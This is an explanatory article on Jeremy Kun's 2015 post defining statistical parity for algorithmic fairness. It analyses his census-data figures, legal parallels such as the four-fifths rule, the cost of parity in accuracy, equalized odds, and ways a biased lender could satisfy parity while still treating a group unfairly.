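# Jeremy Kun's post on statistical parity as a definition of algorithmic fairness

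## How the post defines and measures statistical parity

Statistical parity is a condition for judging whether a decision rule treats two groups of people alike. A rule satisfies it when nearly the same share of each group receives the favourable outcome, such as a loan or a job interview. Many researchers call it demographic parity. It belongs to algorithmic fairness, a field in which computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists try to define discrimination by software precisely enough to check for it.

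Jeremy Kun, then a mathematics researcher at the University of Illinois at Chicago, explained statistical parity in October 2015 in "One definition of algorithmic fairness: statistical parity". The post appeared on Math ∩ Programming, a blog where he works through mathematics with short programs. It continued an argument he had begun there three months earlier.

### The problem Kun set up in July 2015

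The July post starts from a 2014 White House report on big data, which warned that algorithms can facilitate illegal discrimination. Kun gives the example of a bank that advertises high-interest loans online and uses an algorithm to choose who sees the advertisement, solely to maximize clicks. In the historical data, poor and less educated people, often from racial minorities, have clicked on such offers more than others, so the algorithm steers bad loans towards them even if nobody at the bank intended it.

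Deleting race from the data does not necessarily stop an algorithm from learning it. The Chicago police used an algorithm to list likely offenders, and Kun quotes a man named Wernick, who defended it by denying that it used any racial or neighbourhood information. Kun calls the defence ignorant. Other columns in the data, such as address or shopping history, can correlate with race, and if those columns help an algorithm predict, it has in effect learned race from them. Kun points out that where race correlates with the thing to be predicted, an algorithm that learns race is doing what its designers built it to do.

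Kun wants the burden of proof to fall on whoever deploys the algorithm. But proving that an algorithm is fair requires a definition of fairness, and the field had not agreed on one. In the October post he contrasts this with the security of random number generators, which does have an accepted definition. An auditor also could not rely on inspecting the algorithm, since by his account even experts could not interpret what many popular learning methods had learned. Statistical parity is a good place to begin because an auditor can check it using only the decisions and the group each person belongs to.

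That same month, Kun spoke at a workshop on fairness in machine learning about changes to AdaBoost, a standard learning algorithm, that seemed to make it fairer.

### The definition

Kun's running example is a bank that makes loans and a prejudice against people who dye their hair teal. The population is a set X, and the people with teal hair form a subset S, the group to be protected from discrimination, whether by law or by the designer's choice. A distribution D gives the probability that each person comes up for a decision, which varies because some people are rich enough never to ask for a loan. The bank's decision rule is a classifier h, which gives each person x the label 1 (loan) or −1 (no loan) and may use randomness.

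Kun then defines the bias of h, or its statistical imparity, as a difference between two rates:

bias(h) = Pr[h(x) = 1, given x outside S] − Pr[h(x) = 1, given x in S]

The probabilities run over both the draw of a person from D and any coin-flipping inside the classifier. If 30% of other applicants get loans and 18% of teals do, the bias is 0.12. A positive value means that the protected group does worse and a negative value that it does better. (Kun's sentence introducing the formula puts the two rates in the opposite order. His program and his results follow the formula.)

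A classifier has statistical parity up to ε when the absolute value of its bias is smaller than ε, so it can fail by favouring teals too much as well as by disfavouring them. Kun doesn't recommend a value for ε, so whoever uses the definition has to choose one. If ε is 0.05 and the bank lends to 30% of everyone else, it passes if it lends to more than 25% but less than 35% of teals.

The formula does not include creditworthiness, so a bank that lends by lottery or lends to nobody has a bias of zero. Kun leaves merit out partly because a classifier's training labels, the past outcomes it learns from, may reflect discrimination.

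Bias depends on both the rule and D, the distribution of people it is applied to. Suppose a bank lends to everyone who earns more than $40,000. The bias of this rule is zero if teal and other applicants have the same incomes, and large if most teal applicants earn little. If the bank discourages teals from applying, it changes D, and the calculation excludes those who stayed away.

Kun notes that the definition extends to several groups and to more than two outcomes, and that the general quantity is called total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each individual outcome. With two outcomes, it equals the absolute value of the bias, because a group that is less likely to get a loan is more likely, by the same amount,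 to be refused one.

Extending the definition to three outcomes can reveal a disparity that the two-label bias misses. Suppose a bank gives 10% of teal applicants a cheap loan, 30% an expensive loan and 60% nothing, while the shares for other applicants are 30%, 10% and 60%. In both groups 40% get a loan, so the two-label bias is zero, but the total variation distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2 + 0, or 0.2. The harm in Kun's July example is similar, since the problem there was the kind of loan people were offered.

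### What the program computes on census data

Kun's program is a direct transcription of the formula. It takes a table of people, a list of their labels, and an instruction about which column and which value mark the protected group. It splits the table in two, works out the fraction of each part that has the label 1, and subtracts the protected group's fraction from the other. A second function does the same for a classifier, by first running the classifier on every person to produce the labels. (As printed, that function refers to a variable called pts where it should use its own input, data. Anyone copying it will need to change that.)

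He ran it on the Adult dataset, a standard test dataset in machine learning. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), the dataset covers 48,842 people from 1994 census data, with 14 features each, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. Kun used the training portion of 32,561 people. The group sizes below come from a profile of that portion by YData (2024), a maker of data-quality software.

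| Protected group | People in the group | Kun's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10,771 | 0.1963 |
| Privately employed | 22,696 | 0.0731 |
| Asian race category | 1,039 | −0.0256 |
| Divorced | 4,443 | 0.1582 |

The share of men with incomes above $50,000 is 19.63 percentage points higher than the share of women, and the share is slightly higher for people in the Asian category than for everyone else. These gaps are not adjusted for age, hours or schooling. They come from recorded incomes, not a classifier's decisions, so "bias" here means only that the two rates differ. In the second row, Kun's program compares the privately employed, who are 70% of the file, with a mixture of government workers, the self-employed and people whose type of employer nobody recorded. The formula works for any subset, including the privately employed, who are hard to see as a group in need of protection.

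The figures depend a good deal on the $50,000 threshold, according to Ding, Hardt and colleagues in *Retiring Adult* (2021). By then more than 300 papers on fairness had used the dataset, but its documentation did not identify the exact source. They traced the data to the Current Population Survey, a regular survey by the US Census Bureau, and rebuilt a slightly larger version with each person's actual income. In 1994 the median income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women.

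Nearly all the women and Black people in the dataset therefore have the same label, which makes them easy to predict. A logistic regression classified 85% of people correctly overall, but 92.7% of women and 91.4% of Black people, whereas models more often do worse on disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues then moved the income threshold in steps from $6,000 to $70,000 and trained a new model at each step. The disparity between men and women in the model's predictions varied substantially with the threshold, and in many cases the $50,000 version understated it. Kun's 0.1963 is correct, but only for one threshold, which is unusually high.

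### A classifier that picks only people of Indian origin

Kun demonstrates the measure on a classifier he calls "stupidly trivial", which gives the label 1 only to people whose country of origin is India. He finds that such people make up 0.00307 of the training data and that the classifier's gender bias is 0.00306. He concludes that predicting on Indian origin "does not bias significantly with respect to gender".

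His printed figures contain enough to recover the people behind them. A share of 0.00307 of 32,561 is exactly 100 people. With 21,790 men and 10,771 women in the file, only one division of the hundred gives the bias that he reports, and it is 89 men and 11 women:

89/21,790 − 11/10,771 = 0.00408 − 0.00102 = 0.00306

The classifier gives the label 1 to about four men in a thousand and one woman in a thousand, so a man is about four times as likely to receive it. If the label meant a loan, few people would call this difference insignificant.

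The difference is small because both rates are low. Neither can fall below zero, so the gap between them cannot exceed the higher rate. If all hundred chosen people had been men, the bias would have been 100/21,790, or 0.0046, and the actual figure is two-thirds of that. If all hundred had been women, the bias would have been −0.0093. So with ε set at 0.01, which sounds strict, every classifier that picks a hundred people from this file has statistical parity between the sexes, including one that picks only men. The same holds wherever the favourable outcome is rare, as with places at a selective university or interviews for a popular job.

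Kun also guesses that the classifier "probably has very low accuracy", since many people of other origins earn $50,000. In fact, its accuracy would be around 76%, against 85% for the logistic regression. About three-quarters of people earn below $50,000, and a classifier that answers no to nearly everyone is right about nearly all of them. It is bad at finding the high earners.

### Differences, ratios and significance tests

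Dividing the lower rate by the higher one removes the ceiling. Another option is a significance test, which measures how far a gap exceeds what chance would produce. For the Indian-origin classifier, if a hundred positive labels were assigned at random in a dataset that is 33% female, women would receive about 33 of them, give or take five, but they received 11. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred thousand tries.

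The table compares the three methods on Kun's cases. The income rates are approximate, calculated from the percentiles in *Retiring Adult* and Kun's differences. The last column uses the ordinary test for two proportions and treats the file as a simple random sample. Statisticians usually call a gap significant when it exceeds about two standard errors.

| Case | Rate outside the group | Rate inside the group | Kun's bias | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | Gap in standard errors |
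|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000, women | 31% | 11% | 0.1963 | 0.36 | 39 |
| Income over $50,000, Asian race category | 24% | 27% | −0.0256 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Indian-origin classifier, women | 0.41% | 0.10% | 0.0031 | 0.25 | 4.7 |

The trivial classifier has the smallest gap of the three cases when measured as a difference, as Kun does, but the largest when measured as a ratio. Its difference is about 1/64 of the income gap between men and women. The test still finds the classifier's gap well beyond chance, while the gap for the Asian category, which is eight times larger on Kun's scale, falls just short of significance because that group has only 1,039 people. Kun's remark about his classifier is therefore wrong if "significantly" has its statistical meaning. The remark is true if the word means "by more than a small ε", but so it would be for almost any rule that picked so few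 people.

Ratios also have a defect, because their value depends on which outcome one counts. If a bank refuses 1% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99 (98% to 99%), but the ratio of refusal rates is 0.5. Kun's measure, the difference between the two groups' rates, is 0.01 for either outcome.

Significance tests depend heavily on the amount of data. If the census file were a tenth of its size, with 9 men chosen out of 2,179 and 1 woman out of 1,077, the difference and the ratio would hardly change, but the gap would fall to about 1.6 standard errors, and chance could reasonably explain it. In the full file, an income gap between the sexes of little more than one percentage point would be significant, whether or not it mattered. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues on such grounds against comparing a single number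 with a fixed threshold, which raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It proposes adapting the test to the size of the group and identifying cases where there are too few data to support any finding of unfairness.

### Adverse impact in law

Kun describes his measure as "the statistical equivalent of the legal doctrine of adverse impact". US employment law recognises two theories of discrimination: disparate treatment, which is intentional, and disparate impact, in which a practice that is neutral on its face falls more harshly on a protected group and can be unlawful without proof of intent. Kun's measure is similar to disparate impact in that it also ignores intent and compares only outcomes. However, adverse impact is not a separate doctrine. An article in the National Law Review describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method for finding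 out whether outcomes differ across groups. Kun's formula therefore matches only the measuring step in a legal argument, though he presents it as equivalent to the whole doctrine.

Even that step is usually measured with a ratio. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies and employers have used for nearly 50 years. It flags a hiring test or similar procedure when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply, the threshold for women is 40%, a difference of 0.10. If it hires 1% of the men, the threshold is 0.8%, a difference of 0.002. No single ε reproduces this rule, because the permitted difference shrinks with the hiring rate. The Indian-origin classifier, with a ratio of 0.25, would fail the rule badly but pass for almost any ε a designer would think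 to set.

In July, Kun wrote that the four-fifths rule defines "disproportionate" precisely, "but this is somehow not enforced as stated". It is not enforced that way because it was never a definition of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim state in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They regard it as a crude screen for practices that deserve a closer look, one that flags some practices it should not and misses others that it should flag.

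In the closer look that decides a case, an employer can defend a procedure with an adverse impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The argument can then turn to whether another procedure would have served as well with less disparity. For example, an employer could lawfully require a licence that fewer teals hold if the job cannot be done without it, even if the bias were 0.15. Statistical parity does not allow for that defence, so it is stricter than the law in such cases. It is also much looser than the four-fifths rule when few people are selected.

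Federal support for disparate-impact claims has declined. In April 2025 President Trump directed all agencies to deprioritise enforcing laws that include this kind of liability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). In lending, the subject of Kun's example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October, Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. In employment, the Justice Department advised in June 2026 that the guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. On its reading, a plaintiff can still succeed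 by proving that a specific practice caused the disparity and naming an equally effective alternative that would cause less of it.

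## The case for parity and its cost in accuracy

A bank can still choose parity where the law does not require it. One reason Kun gives for considering it is that the training labels may be wrong. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of people it labels the same way the records do. If loan officers used to mark creditworthy teals as bad risks, the classifier that scores best will mark similar people as bad risks too.

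### Labels that record discrimination

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, St George's, a London hospital, developed a program for the first screening of applicants to its medical school. According to Foulds and Pan in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, the developers adjusted the program until its scores had a correlation of more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program copied the panel very accurately, and in doing so it gave women and members of racial minorities a lower chance of an interview.

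Accuracy and fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 teals and 100 other people apply for loans, and 30 people in each group would repay. The bank's records correctly mark all 30 creditworthy applicants in the other group as good risks, but only 18 of the teals, because officers wrongly recorded 12 creditworthy teals as bad risks.

| Classifier | Loans to teals | Loans to others | Bias | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
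|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 18 | 30 | 0.12 | 100% | 94% |
| Approves everyone who would repay | 30 | 30 | 0 | 94% | 100% |

A developer who has only the records and looks only at accuracy will choose the first classifier, which would fail a parity check. But as Kun concedes, parity does not identify the 12 teals the officers misjudged. A classifier that approved 12 teals who would default would also have a bias of zero, and finding the right ones takes knowledge of lending that the labels don't contain.

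Overall accuracy is a poor indicator of bad labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a test on the census data that uses balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on high earners and on low earners. A logistic regression scored 0.77 with the original labels, 0.76 after the researchers flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative, and 0.73 after they flipped all of them. The drop was small because women make up only about 15% of the high earners.

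### Society's decision

Kun also concedes that nothing shows parity to be the correct aim. Teals may in fact repay less often, in which case enforcing parity means "going against a fact of Nature". He offers the counterargument that if society has decided to protect teals whatever the facts about them, parity is correct by definition and the designer's job is to achieve it.

This argument is too quick to equate protection with parity. A society could protect teals by forbidding banks to consider hair colour, or by requiring them to justify any disparity, as US employment law has done. Neither policy requires that teals get loans at the same rate as everyone else, so parity reflects society's decision only if that decision was about outcomes.

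One reason to decide that way comes from Foulds and Pan, who separate the statistical task of predicting a label from the economic task of making a decision. Repayment is convenient to measure, but a good lending policy may have other aims, including less inequality. They also recall a 1965 speech by President Lyndon Johnson, which a later writer summarised as a race in which one runner's legs are shackled. By the time the judges remove the shackles, he is forty yards behind, and letting the race continue on equal terms doesn't make it fair. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a related philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that present measurements miss potential that people could not develop because they had unequal access to resources.

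These arguments hold even if every label is correct, but in that case parity does reduce accuracy. Some of the extra loans will go to people who default, which can hurt them as well as the bank. The case for parity is stronger in university admissions, where the people admitted get a chance to develop potential that the measurements missed.

### Redundant encodings

According to Dwork and colleagues, parity also neutralises redundant encodings, their name for columns that can stand in for a deleted one. If the bank refuses everyone from a district where most teals live, an auditor can see the gap in loan rates between teals and other applicants without having to discover that the address column produced it.

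Under exact parity, an observer who learns that someone got a loan learns nothing about whether that person is teal. Dwork and colleagues extend this guarantee to approximate parity, with the same tolerance ε, but the extension fails when the favourable outcome is rare. Kun's Indian-origin classifier, for example, has a gender bias of only 0.003. But women make up 33% of the census file and 11% of the people it picks, so being picked reveals a good deal about a person's sex.

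### How much accuracy parity costs

Kun writes that when the labels reflect discrimination, achieving parity "necessarily reduces the accuracy" of a classifier. A short calculation gives the minimum reduction.

Call the share of a group with positive labels in the records its base rate, b. Suppose a classifier with exact parity gives positive labels to a share r of each group. If r is higher than b, at least r − b of the group must be people whom the classifier approved against the records. If r is lower, it must have refused at least b − r against the records. Either way, the error rate in that group is at least |b − r|. If the protected group is a share p of the population, with base rate b₁, and everyone else has base rate b₀, then

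overall error ≥ (1 − p)|b₀ − r| + p|b₁ − r|

The right-hand side is smallest when r equals the base rate of the larger group, because then all the forced errors fall in the smaller one. So

overall error ≥ (gap in base rates) × (smaller group's share of the population)

For men and women in the census training data, the minimum loss in accuracy is 0.1963 × 0.331, or about 6.5%. Starting from perfect predictions, the way to reach parity with the fewest errors would be to label about 2,100 lower-earning women as high earners and leave the men's labels unchanged. In the loan example, the formula gives 0.12 × 0.5, or 6%, which is the accuracy the fair classifier lost when measured against the records. Allowing a tolerance of ε reduces the gap in the formula by ε, so an ε of 0.05 lowers the census minimum to 4.8%.

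In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a version that does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. This matters for small minorities because a classifier can be wrong about most of a tiny group and still have a low overall error.

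Parity therefore rules out perfect accuracy whenever base rates differ. It need not make an ordinary classifier less accurate, because ordinary classifiers already make many more errors than parity requires. The logistic regression mentioned earlier misclassifies roughly 15% of people. In principle, another classifier could make the same number of errors but distribute them so that men and women get positive labels at equal rates.

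Even the most accurate classifier that can be built from a given set of columns loses accuracy when it is adjusted to reach parity, unless it had parity already. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) studies this classifier, which gives a positive label to everyone whose true label is positive with a probability of at least 50%. If two groups then get positive labels at different rates, lowering the threshold for one group and raising it for the other closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. Each changed label is more likely to be wrong than the one it replaced. For a woman with a 40% probability of high earnings, changing the label from negative to positive raises the chance of error from 40% to 60%.

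Classifiers trained on limited data usually fall short of that ideal, so there is room to improve both accuracy and parity. Foulds and Pan have seen cases where a penalty for disparity slightly raised accuracy on new data, because it stopped the model from fitting quirks of its training set.

Zhao and Gordon measured the loss in accuracy on a cleaned version of the census data. They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network predicted each person's sex from the first one's internal features. The more weight they put on making the second network fail, the more strongly training pushed the first to remove information about sex from those features.

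| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Gap between men and women in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.190 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.113 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.032 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.028 |

Removing five-sixths of the gap lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pushing further lowered it by another 3.5 points and barely narrowed the gap. Even at a weight of 5, the error was about three times the minimum that the formula gives for a gap of 0.032, so this model and method limited accuracy more than the mathematical bound did. A designer can avoid settings that lose accuracy for almost no reduction in the gap. Foulds and Pan usually look for the smallest disparity that keeps accuracy at or above 95% of the original model's.

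Kun's "necessarily" is therefore too strong. His claim holds for a classifier that reproduces biased labels perfectly, and for the best possible classifier if it has a gap, but not for every classifier a bank might train.

### Hardt's objection and equal error rates

In 2016 Moritz Hardt, a co-author of *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote that his main complaint about parity's effect on accuracy was that it can rule out even a perfect predictor. If an advertiser knew exactly who would buy a product, showing the advertisement to those people would reflect what they want, and Hardt thinks it could hardly count as discrimination. But parity forbids this if one group is more likely to buy than the other. He allowed that parity is reasonable for some applications but called any paper that adopts it as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed".

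Foulds and Pan reply that the loss of accuracy is "by design". A designer who imposes strict parity assumes that the disparity in the data is mostly unfair, and a classifier that matches such data perfectly will perpetuate the unfairness. In the loan example, the "perfect" predictor refuses loans to 12 creditworthy teals.

The reply works well when the label is somebody's judgement, as at St George's. It does little to answer Hardt's own example, where the label records whether someone made a purchase. So parity is a poor general measure, as Hardt says, but Foulds and Pan are right to defend it for particular uses. They advise against it where a disparity has legitimate causes.

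Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equal error rates instead, a criterion also known as equalized odds. The classifier must approve the same share of each group among people whose recorded label is positive, and likewise among people whose label is negative. A perfect predictor satisfies the criterion because it makes no errors in either group.

The criterion depends on the labels more directly than accuracy does. The classifier that approves everyone who would repay fails the test against the bank's records, because it approves 12 of the 82 teals marked as bad risks and none of the 70 non-teals marked that way. The classifier that copies the records passes. An auditor who trusted those labels would therefore reject the fair classifier and accept the discriminatory one. Parity avoids this mistake because it doesn't use labels.

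A bank that wants both criteria will usually be disappointed. In January 2026 Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, showed that a classifier can satisfy both exactly only if the base rates are equal or its decisions are random. If error rates are equal, then

gap in approval rates = (gap in base rates) × (share of positives approved − share of negatives approved)

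The left side is zero only when one of the factors on the right is zero. In their mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. A classifier that approves 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in both groups approves 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank could approve 30% of each group and still accept 70% of repayers, but it would then approve 10% of the experienced non-repayers and 26% of the young ones. The only way to equalise all three rates across the groups is to approve the same share of repayers as non-repayers, as a lottery would.

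A classifier can approximately equalize both approval rates and error rates across groups, but with a tradeoff. A result in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) implies that if a classifier for the census data approves 60% of high earners and 10% of low earners, its gap in approval rates and its largest gap in error rates must add up to at least 0.098. Matsui Smola and Smola think the choice between the two criteria should depend on the setting. Courts might prioritize error rates, while employers might prioritize selection rates. Bargh and colleagues base the choice on the quality of the labels, since whether someone repaid a loan is a matter of fact, while past hiring decisions may be discriminatory.

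### People or their past treatment

The choice between parity and accuracy depends on whether a difference in recorded outcomes reflects the people themselves or how others have treated them. No calculation on the labels can determine which, because the bank's records would be the same if only 18 of the 100 teals were creditworthy.

When nobody knows whether a disparity is fair, Foulds and Pan argue for assuming that it is unfair, provided that there is some reason to suspect so and that parity reduces accuracy only slightly. A mistaken correction harms the advantaged group, which can usually bear the harm better than the disadvantaged group can bear an unfair disparity left uncorrected. This default is sensible for groups but less so for individuals, because the person who loses a loan to the correction may be among the poorest in the advantaged group.

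Evidence from outside the records is better than a default. The bank could lend to a random sample of the 82 teals marked as bad risks. If the officers wrongly marked 12 of them, about 15% of the sample should repay, compared with none if the records are right. An employer could ask new assessors to grade old applications with the names removed. When such trials are impractical, Foulds and Pan recommend consulting studies of discrimination in similar settings.

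Sometimes a missing fact explains the gap between groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men to graduate study at a higher rate than women, although more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had applied more often to the selective departments. Equalising the overall rates would have corrected for discrimination for which the admissions figures gave no evidence.

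Accurate labels are harder to interpret, because past treatment can change the outcome itself. If a bank charged teals more interest and some defaulted as a result, a trial that charged them the same high rates would confirm the records. A trial could detect the bank's part in the defaults only by offering teals the same terms as everyone else and checking whether they then repaid as often. The census gap raises the same difficulty, since the incomes may be accurate and still include the effects of pay discrimination. Separating those effects from differences in hours or occupation would take evidence about how employers set pay, whom they hired, and why men and women ended up in different jobs.

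## How parity can be satisfied unfairly

Even when equal loan rates are the right aim, a bank can achieve them by lending to the wrong people. Kun warns that parity "can be gamed by an actively biased adversary", meaning someone who wants to harm teals and deliberately lends in a way that still passes the test.

His examples come from Dwork and colleagues, who give two lists. An appendix titled "Catalog of Evils" describes six discriminatory practices:

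- openly giving members of the protected group a worse outcome
- doing the same through a redundant encoding
- redlining, which means denying financial services to particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour
- cutting off any segment of customers in which the group is overrepresented
- the self-fulfilling prophecy
- reverse tokenism

An auditor who checks for parity will normally notice open discrimination, redundant encodings, redlining and cut-offs, but may miss self-fulfilling prophecies and reverse tokenism, the two that Kun retells. The body of the paper has a shorter list of three cases in which parity holds but individuals still suffer: reduced utility, the self-fulfilling prophecy and subset targeting.

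### Self-fulfilling prophecies

Suppose 100 teals and 100 other people apply for loans, 40 people in each group would repay, and the bank makes 30 loans to each group. It chooses the 30 non-teals carefully, and all of them repay. The table shows three ways it could choose the teals.

| How the bank chooses 30 teals | Bias | Default rate, others | Default rate, teals | Creditworthy teals refused |
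|---|---|---|---|---|
| As carefully as it chooses the others | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Only people who will default | 0 | 0% | 100% | 40 |
| At random | 0 | 0% | about 60% | about 28 |

A bank that deliberately picks teals who will default loses money on 30 loans, but it can later cite those loans as a reason not to lend to teals. Dwork and colleagues call this senseless, and few banks would accept such a loss to justify refusing teals later. Random choice is more plausible because it requires only indifference to which teals get loans, not malice. The bank would then see 60% of its teal borrowers default and none of its other borrowers, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. If it had chosen the others at random too, about 60% of them would have defaulted.

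An auditor could easily misread these default rates, because teals would also default more often than other borrowers if the bank had lowered its standards to help them. The evidence against the bank is the creditworthy teals it refused, but it has no record that they would have repaid because they never got loans.

Dwork and colleagues mention a variant that apparently happens in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms comply but take less care to invite the strongest ones. The minority candidates they do invite then compete badly against carefully chosen rivals.

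Scarce data can have the same effect. Hardt imagines a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to an equal share of Black people, but to less affluent ones who are unlikely to visit. This satisfies parity. No advertiser would want to waste promotions this way, but the chain might do so unintentionally if it has much less data about Black customers, because it may know whom to target in the majority and be close to guessing in the minority.

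Dwork and colleagues use the term "reduced utility" for cases where an organisation wrongly applies a rule that works for one group to both. Suppose each group has 100 graduates, 50 in finance and 50 in engineering, and 20 of the 100 are highly talented. Teal culture steers talented people towards engineering, so 18 of the 20 talented teals are engineers, while 18 of the 20 talented non-teals are in finance. A firm that interviews all the finance graduates sees 50 people from each group, but it meets 18 talented non-teals and only two talented teals. Because it ignores hair colour, it misses the 18 it would have met by interviewing engineers from the teal group and finance graduates from the other.

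### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A bank can also harm teals while choosing the most creditworthy among them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose borrowers' credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default. If repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 20 points on average, one with a 70% chance gains 5, and one with a 50% chance loses 25.

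If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, it will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and its borrowers' credit scores will rise on average. If a smaller share of teals than of others reaches 80%, the bank may have to lower its threshold for teals to equalise the loan rates. Lowering it to 70% helps teals, since the additional borrowers' scores still rise on average. At 50%, many of the additional borrowers' scores fall, and if there are enough of these borrowers, the average teal score falls too.

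Liu and colleagues proved that equal loan rates can raise the protected group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers it. They also found that a decline is less likely if the bank underestimates how often the protected group repays, because the people it considers poor risks are then more likely to repay than it thinks. In their model, a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score, so the results leave out direct harm from being unable to borrow.

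Loans can also make people more creditworthy, for instance by paying for training. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) studied what happens when the same applicants return after earlier decisions have changed their scores. They compared policies that weigh the lender's losses and fairness differently. Before anyone has borrowed, a fairer policy costs the lender more. Later it can be better for the lender as well, if lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leaves them cheaper to lend to next time than refusing them would. If parity also means fewer loans for the advantaged group, the lender benefits only if it gains more on one group than it loses on the other.

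Valdrighi and colleagues found on credit-score data that policies with only a small weight on fairness were inferior in this sense when the lender counted only the loans it made. But they warn against measuring the lender's success by accuracy. If loans ruin some borrowers, their defaults become easy to predict, and accuracy improves because they are worse off.

### Subset targeting

Parity for a whole group does not imply parity for its parts. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser that shows a product to the members of the protected group who are most likely to want it and the members of the general population who are least likely to want it. Suppose the protected group is 100 teals in a population of 1,000, and 10% of teals and 10% of everyone else see the advertisement. If 8 of the 10 teals click on it and 2 of the 90 others do, teals make up 10% of the population but 80% of the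 people who click. The advertiser has found a way to identify teals, even though it showed the advertisement to both groups at the same rate.

Dwork and colleagues also apply the idea to health. Suppose the law protects people with HIV, and a company wants to avoid the smaller number who have AIDS. It puts everyone with AIDS into one marketing category, then adds enough HIV-negative people that the category contains the same percentage of people with HIV as of people without it. The company then refuses to deal with anyone in the category. Dwork and colleagues say this sacrifices only a small amount of HIV-negative business, but that is true only if few people with HIV have AIDS. The company gives up 5% of its HIV-negative customers if 5% of people with HIV have AIDS, and half if half do.

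A classifier can treat a subgroup badly without anyone intending it. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the example of a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier approves all the Black men and all the white women. It has parity by race and by sex, because it approves half of each race and half of each sex, but it approves no Black women or white men. Kearns and colleagues found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

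An auditor can also check combinations of protected attributes, but just 18 yes-or-no attributes define 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a mistreated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice. The auditor also can't demand parity for every conceivable subset, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Checking combinations would expose a bank that refuses teal women, but not one that lends to teals only if they are uncreditworthy.

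### Reverse tokenism

Tokenism usually means accepting one member of a disadvantaged group for show. In reverse tokenism, the bank refuses one excellent applicant from outside the group, whom Kun calls Martha. When a teal complains of discrimination, the bank replies that it also turned down Martha, who was much better qualified.

This costs the bank only the profit on one good loan, and it gives the bank an answer to any number of complaints. It also barely changes the bias. If the bank was going to lend to 30 of 100 people in each group and then refuses Martha, it lends to 29 non-teals and 30 teals, so the bias moves from 0 to −0.01, slightly in the teals' favour. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the bias would move by only 0.001, and if the bank gives Martha's loan to another non-teal, it doesn't move at all.

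It is a bad answer, because one refusal does not show how often the bank refuses people like Martha. Suppose the bank chose its teal borrowers at random, as in the earlier example. It would have refused about 28 of the 40 creditworthy teals and 11 of the 40 creditworthy non-teals, one of them Martha. A teal could rightly complain that creditworthy teals fared much worse. Dwork and colleagues' own rule, that similar people must be treated similarly, would forbid both lending at random and refusing Martha.

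### A test without an adversary

Kun had reservations about these examples. Nobody had formalised his two favourites, and he didn't know how much they affected existing algorithms. He noted that changing one person's label has little effect on many learning algorithms, so a single Martha in the training data would probably make no difference.

Three months later, Fish, Kun and Lelkes (2016) published an experiment on a related weakness, in which nobody was trying to cheat. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* tested whether a method that is plainly unfair to individuals could do well on accuracy and parity, the two measures researchers normally reported.

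Fish and colleagues describe an unfair method called random relabelling, which takes a trained classifier and changes randomly chosen negative labels in the protected group to positive until the expected bias is zero. If a bank approves 30% of non-teals and 18% of teals, it refuses 82 of every 100 teals, and relabelling gives each of them a 12/82 chance of a loan, or about 15%. They compare this to closing a pay gap by giving raises to a random group of women.

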